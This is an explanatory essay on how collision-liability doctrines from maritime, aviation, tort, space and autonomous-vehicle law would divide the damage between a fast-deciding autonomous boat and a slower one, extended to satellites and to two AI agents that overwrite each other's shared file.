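|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 5 s | 47 s | 8 s |
| 30 s | 5 s | 17 s | 8 s |
| 13 s | 5 s | 0 s | 8 s |
| 10 s | 2 s | 0 s | 8 s |
| 8 s | 0 s | 0 s | 8 s |

With 13 seconds of warning, the second stage disappears. With 10 seconds, A can still follow Rule 17 as written, but it must leave its course before B has had time to respond, so it cannot base that decision on whether B has failed to act.

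Giving A a faster computer hardly changes this. If A could recognize B's turn the instant it began, the second stage would disappear at 11 seconds instead of 13. A would still have to wait for B's response, and B would still need 8 seconds to turn.

### Every pilot must look out

American aviation law places the duty on both pilots at once, rather than in stages. Section 91.113 of the federal regulations requires everyone who operates an aircraft to watch for and avoid other aircraft whenever the weather permits, regardless of who has the right of way. The pilot without priority must also give way, and may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless well clear of it.

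The international rules of the air require the pilot with priority to hold heading and speed, but the section doesn't. An American pilot with priority can therefore start avoiding a collision without waiting for the other pilot to fail to give way. This saves time when closing speeds are high, but makes it harder for the other pilot to predict what will happen. If A and B were aircraft under these rules, A's thirty turns would not automatically break a duty to hold course. A's operator would still have to explain why A turned towards an aircraft it should have seen and avoided.

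### A donkey on the highway

Under the common law of nineteenth-century England, a person who was partly to blame for their own loss in an accident on land could recover nothing. If a court applied this rule to the survey boats and found both at fault, each owner would pay for their own repairs.

*Davies v Mann* (1842) created an exception. Davies had tied his donkey's front legs together and left it on a public road, where Mann's wagon ran it over. The court allowed Davies to recover the donkey's value even if he had been wrong to leave it there, because the wagon driver could have avoided hitting it with ordinary care. Lawyers came to call this rule last clear chance. The side that negligently missed the final opportunity to prevent the accident bears the whole loss.

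In the boat case, A made thirty decisions while B was preparing one. That doesn't prove that A had the last chance, because a decision helps only if the boat has time to carry it out. If A needs 5 seconds to get clear and B needs 8, then between 8 and 5 seconds before the collision, only A can still prevent it alone. A would then have the last chance, and its owner would pay for both boats.

This perversely gives B's owner an advantage for having a slower boat. *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* (1916) limited such advantages. A railway car with defective brakes hit a wagon at a crossing. The car's driver had seen the wagon early enough to stop if the brakes had been good. The railway could not escape liability by arguing that its driver had no chance to stop, because its own earlier neglect had removed that chance. B's owner might likewise lose the advantage if careful operators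 would not have used such slow software in a busy harbour.

### Decisions in sudden danger

The law also makes allowances for people who must decide in an emergency. In 1878 the collier *Bywell Castle* collided with the pleasure steamer *Princess Alice* on the Thames, killing more than 600 people. Just before the collision, the collier's crew turned the wrong way. In *The Bywell Castle* (1879), the Court of Appeal excused them because the steamer's wrongful turn had put them in extreme danger with hardly any time to think.

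This helps B more than A. If A unexpectedly swung towards B and B turned the wrong way in the last second, B's owner could ask for the allowance, but A's owner could not, because A had created the emergency. The allowance would not cover anything B had done wrong before the danger arose, such as going too fast for a boat that takes 3 seconds to respond.

It is less clear whether a computer's choice deserves the same leniency. A sailor may panic, but software follows the same program in an emergency as at any other time, and its designers may have had months to prepare it. A court could therefore judge whether the design was reasonable instead of judging the final choice. Missing information and slow rudders would still count in B's favour, because they limit a computer as much as a person. No court appears to have settled how this doctrine applies to an autonomous vessel.

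### Dividing the bill

When two ships collided and both were at fault, English courts used to make each side bear half of the total damage, however unequal their faults were. Under the 1910 Collision Convention, each ship at fault is instead liable in proportion to its degree of fault. Courts divide the liability equally only if they find the degrees of fault equal or can't determine them.

The United States did not join the convention and kept the rule of equal division. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *United States v Reliable Transfer* (1975), a case about a tanker that ran aground near New York after a Coast Guard light failed. The trial court had put 75 percent of the fault on the tanker and 25 percent on the Coast Guard, but under the old rule each had to bear half the loss. The Supreme Court adopted proportionate fault, again with equal shares as the fallback.

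These courts divide the cost of a collision according to what each side did wrong, so an equal split does not mean that each agent should have made half of the maneuver. ORCA divides the movement itself between two robots, before any collision.

To divide the cost of the survey boats, a court could count A's change of course against A's owner, and B's failure to act early or allow enough room against B's owner. Rule 8 also requires a vessel to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. B could have slowed down as soon as A's movements became hard to follow, even though it could not have made its computer faster during the encounter. If the court put 60 percent of the fault on A, A's owner would bear £36,000 of the £60,000 total, and B's owner £24,000.

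### Priority, and 70 percent of the blame

The *Ever Smart* case shows how little priority may count when a court divides liability. The Supreme Court decided that *Ever Smart* had priority, then sent the case back for a new division. In *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*, the original judge, Teare (2022), moved from 80 percent on *Ever Smart* and 20 percent on *Alexandra 1* to a split of 70 to 30. *Ever Smart* still bore most of the liability, even with the crossing rules now against *Alexandra 1*.

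*Alexandra 1* had not kept clear. Its master overheard a radio conversation between a tug and the port, thought *Ever Smart* was taking part, and concluded that *Ever Smart* would turn left after leaving the channel. The turn made no sense to him, but he didn't ask about it. He kept moving slowly across the approach to the channel and reversed the engines only about two minutes before the collision.

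*Ever Smart*'s crew knew even less about what was happening. The ship was on the wrong side of the channel, and its pilot had warned the master about a vessel on the left before disembarking. The master probably saw *Alexandra 1* shortly afterwards but didn't keep watching it. Four minutes before the collision, the crew put the engines to full ahead. According to EGA Legal's summary of the judgment, the lack of a lookout was a "gross" fault, and with a lookout the ships could still have avoided the consequences of *Alexandra 1*'s failure.

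That reasoning resembles last clear chance, but it led to a larger share of the liability rather than all of it. Teare assessed both how far each ship's faults had caused the collision and how blameworthy they were. A court that followed this approach would ask not only how often A's computer made decisions, but also whether it took B into account at all when it chose each new heading.

The change in the split was worth about $1.2 million. *Alexandra 1*'s recoverable loss was about $9.3 million and *Ever Smart*'s about $2.5 million. Excluding interest and legal costs, *Ever Smart*'s owners would have owed a net sum of about $6.9 million under the first split and $5.8 million under the second.

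### Fault in space

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for a collision between satellites only if the damage is due to its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. It is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight without proof of fault. A launching state is one that launched the object, arranged the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it.

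The convention does not define fault, and without right-of-way rules in orbit, a court has little to judge conduct by. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with due regard to one another's interests, but it does not specify when an operator should move or in which direction. The law firm CMS's *Navigating the Orbital Superhighway* (2026) claims that there is no duty to prevent a collision, which is slightly too strong given the due-regard requirement.

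If A and B were satellites, B's state would probably argue that A's operator was at fault for changing A's path without notice. As evidence, it could cite the forecasts A had shared or any agreement between the operators. Without such evidence, it might fail to prove fault, and each side would then bear its own loss. No state made a claim under the convention after the Iridium and Cosmos satellites collided in 2009, and no tribunal appears to have decided what fault means in such a case.

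The same £60,000 of damage could therefore fall on the two owners in quite different ways:

| Doctrine | What the court finds | A's owner bears | B's owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old common-law rule for accidents on land | Both at fault, and neither had a last clear chance | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| Last clear chance | A negligently missed the final opportunity | £60,000 | £0 |
| Sudden danger | A caused the emergency, and B had no earlier fault | £60,000 | £0 |
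| Equal division | Both at fault | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Proportionate fault | A 60 percent, B 40 percent | £36,000 | £24,000 |
| Fault in space | Neither side can prove the other's fault | £40,000 | £20,000 |

A does not win under any of these doctrines simply because it had priority. The doctrines differ mainly in which mistakes count. Last clear chance gives nearly all the weight to mistakes at the end of the encounter, when a fast agent is most likely to have had an option left. Proportionate fault also counts what B did earlier, when even a slow boat had time to reduce speed.

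### Who answers for the machine?

A boat can't pay compensation, so the law has to assign every share of fault to a person, a company or a state. For road vehicles, the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility among several such parties.

The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible to the regulator for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and can be fined or lose its authorisation. The person in the driving seat, the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on, but still has duties such as keeping the car insured. If the car signals the user to take over, it must allow enough time to do so, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. A licensed operator must oversee the vehicle on journeys without a user-in-charge.

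The Act requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is for authorising vehicles and does not determine how damages are divided. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. Suppose A is an insured self-driving car and B has a human driver. If A causes the crash, even partly, its insurer has to compensate B's driver, who doesn't have to prove that anyone wrote bad software. The payment is smaller if B's driver was also at fault. A's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable.

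Germany makes the keeper of a vehicle liable without proof of fault, even when the vehicle drives itself. If two vehicles collide, the courts divide the loss mainly by how much each one contributed to it. A driverless vehicle must also have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes.

American law varies by state. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. In 2025 a Florida jury put 67 percent of the fault for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

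The voluntary code for autonomous ships keeps a human master responsible. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) points out that it is hard to hold human operators accountable for automated decisions they can't understand or explain. A master supervising A from ashore might see thirty new headings appear in 3 seconds and have no practical chance to question any of them. It would be fairer to judge the master on the decision to let A operate that way in a harbour.

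### Software agents without a collision code

Now suppose A and B are AI agents that share a file of delivery orders. A changes the file ten times a second. B reads it, processes it for 3 seconds and saves its own version, which erases thirty of A's changes. No public code comparable to the sea rules determines which of them should have waited.

If one company runs both agents, it bears the loss unless its contract lets it recover something from a supplier. If the agents belong to different companies, a court would probably begin with their contracts and the terms of the service that hosts the file. Those terms could give one agent priority, limit how often it may write, or require a version check before saving. Without a contract, B's owner might still be liable for negligence, but English courts rarely award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial.

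The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for destroyed or corrupted data without proving negligence. It doesn't help the companies in this example, because it covers only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

A court judging B's conduct without a code could look at what careful programmers normally do, but common practice would not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners had not yet fitted radios, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A version check that takes almost no effort might be such a precaution for B.

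The *Ever Smart* ruling supports agreeing on priority beforehand instead of relying on good practice. The owners of *Alexandra 1* had argued that good seamanship could fill the gap if the crossing rules did not apply. The Supreme Court replied that it is safer for two crews to know which of them must keep clear than for each to take sensible but unspecified action. Software agents are less safe in the same way when their owners rely only on "reasonable care", because no rule settles which agent must give way.

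No court appears to have ruled on how to share the loss when two AI agents overwrite each other's work. The nearest decisions are about different problems:

- In *eBay v Bidder's Edge* (2000), a California court temporarily barred a company from sending automated requests to eBay without permission. It was sending about 100,000 a day, less than 2 percent of eBay's traffic, but the judge was concerned about what would happen if others did the same.
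- In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's platform. Singapore's highest court did not let Quoine cancel the trades. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew, because the program only did what he had written.
- In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot had given him wrong information about fares. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

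*Moffatt* suggests that A's owner could not shift responsibility to A. The reasoning in *Quoine* is harder to apply, because a language model's programmers don't write out each of its decisions and may not be able to predict them.

Courts could take a long time to fill these gaps. The sea rules have existed for well over a century, yet Clark and Shour (2021), in *UK Supreme Court clarifies the applicability of the Crossing Rules*, note that almost half a century had passed since the UK's highest court last heard a collision appeal.

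A court will also need records. Teare had an audio recording and an agreed plot of both ships' tracks, which he followed minute by minute. For the survey boats, a log with one entry a second would leave out nine out of ten of A's decisions.
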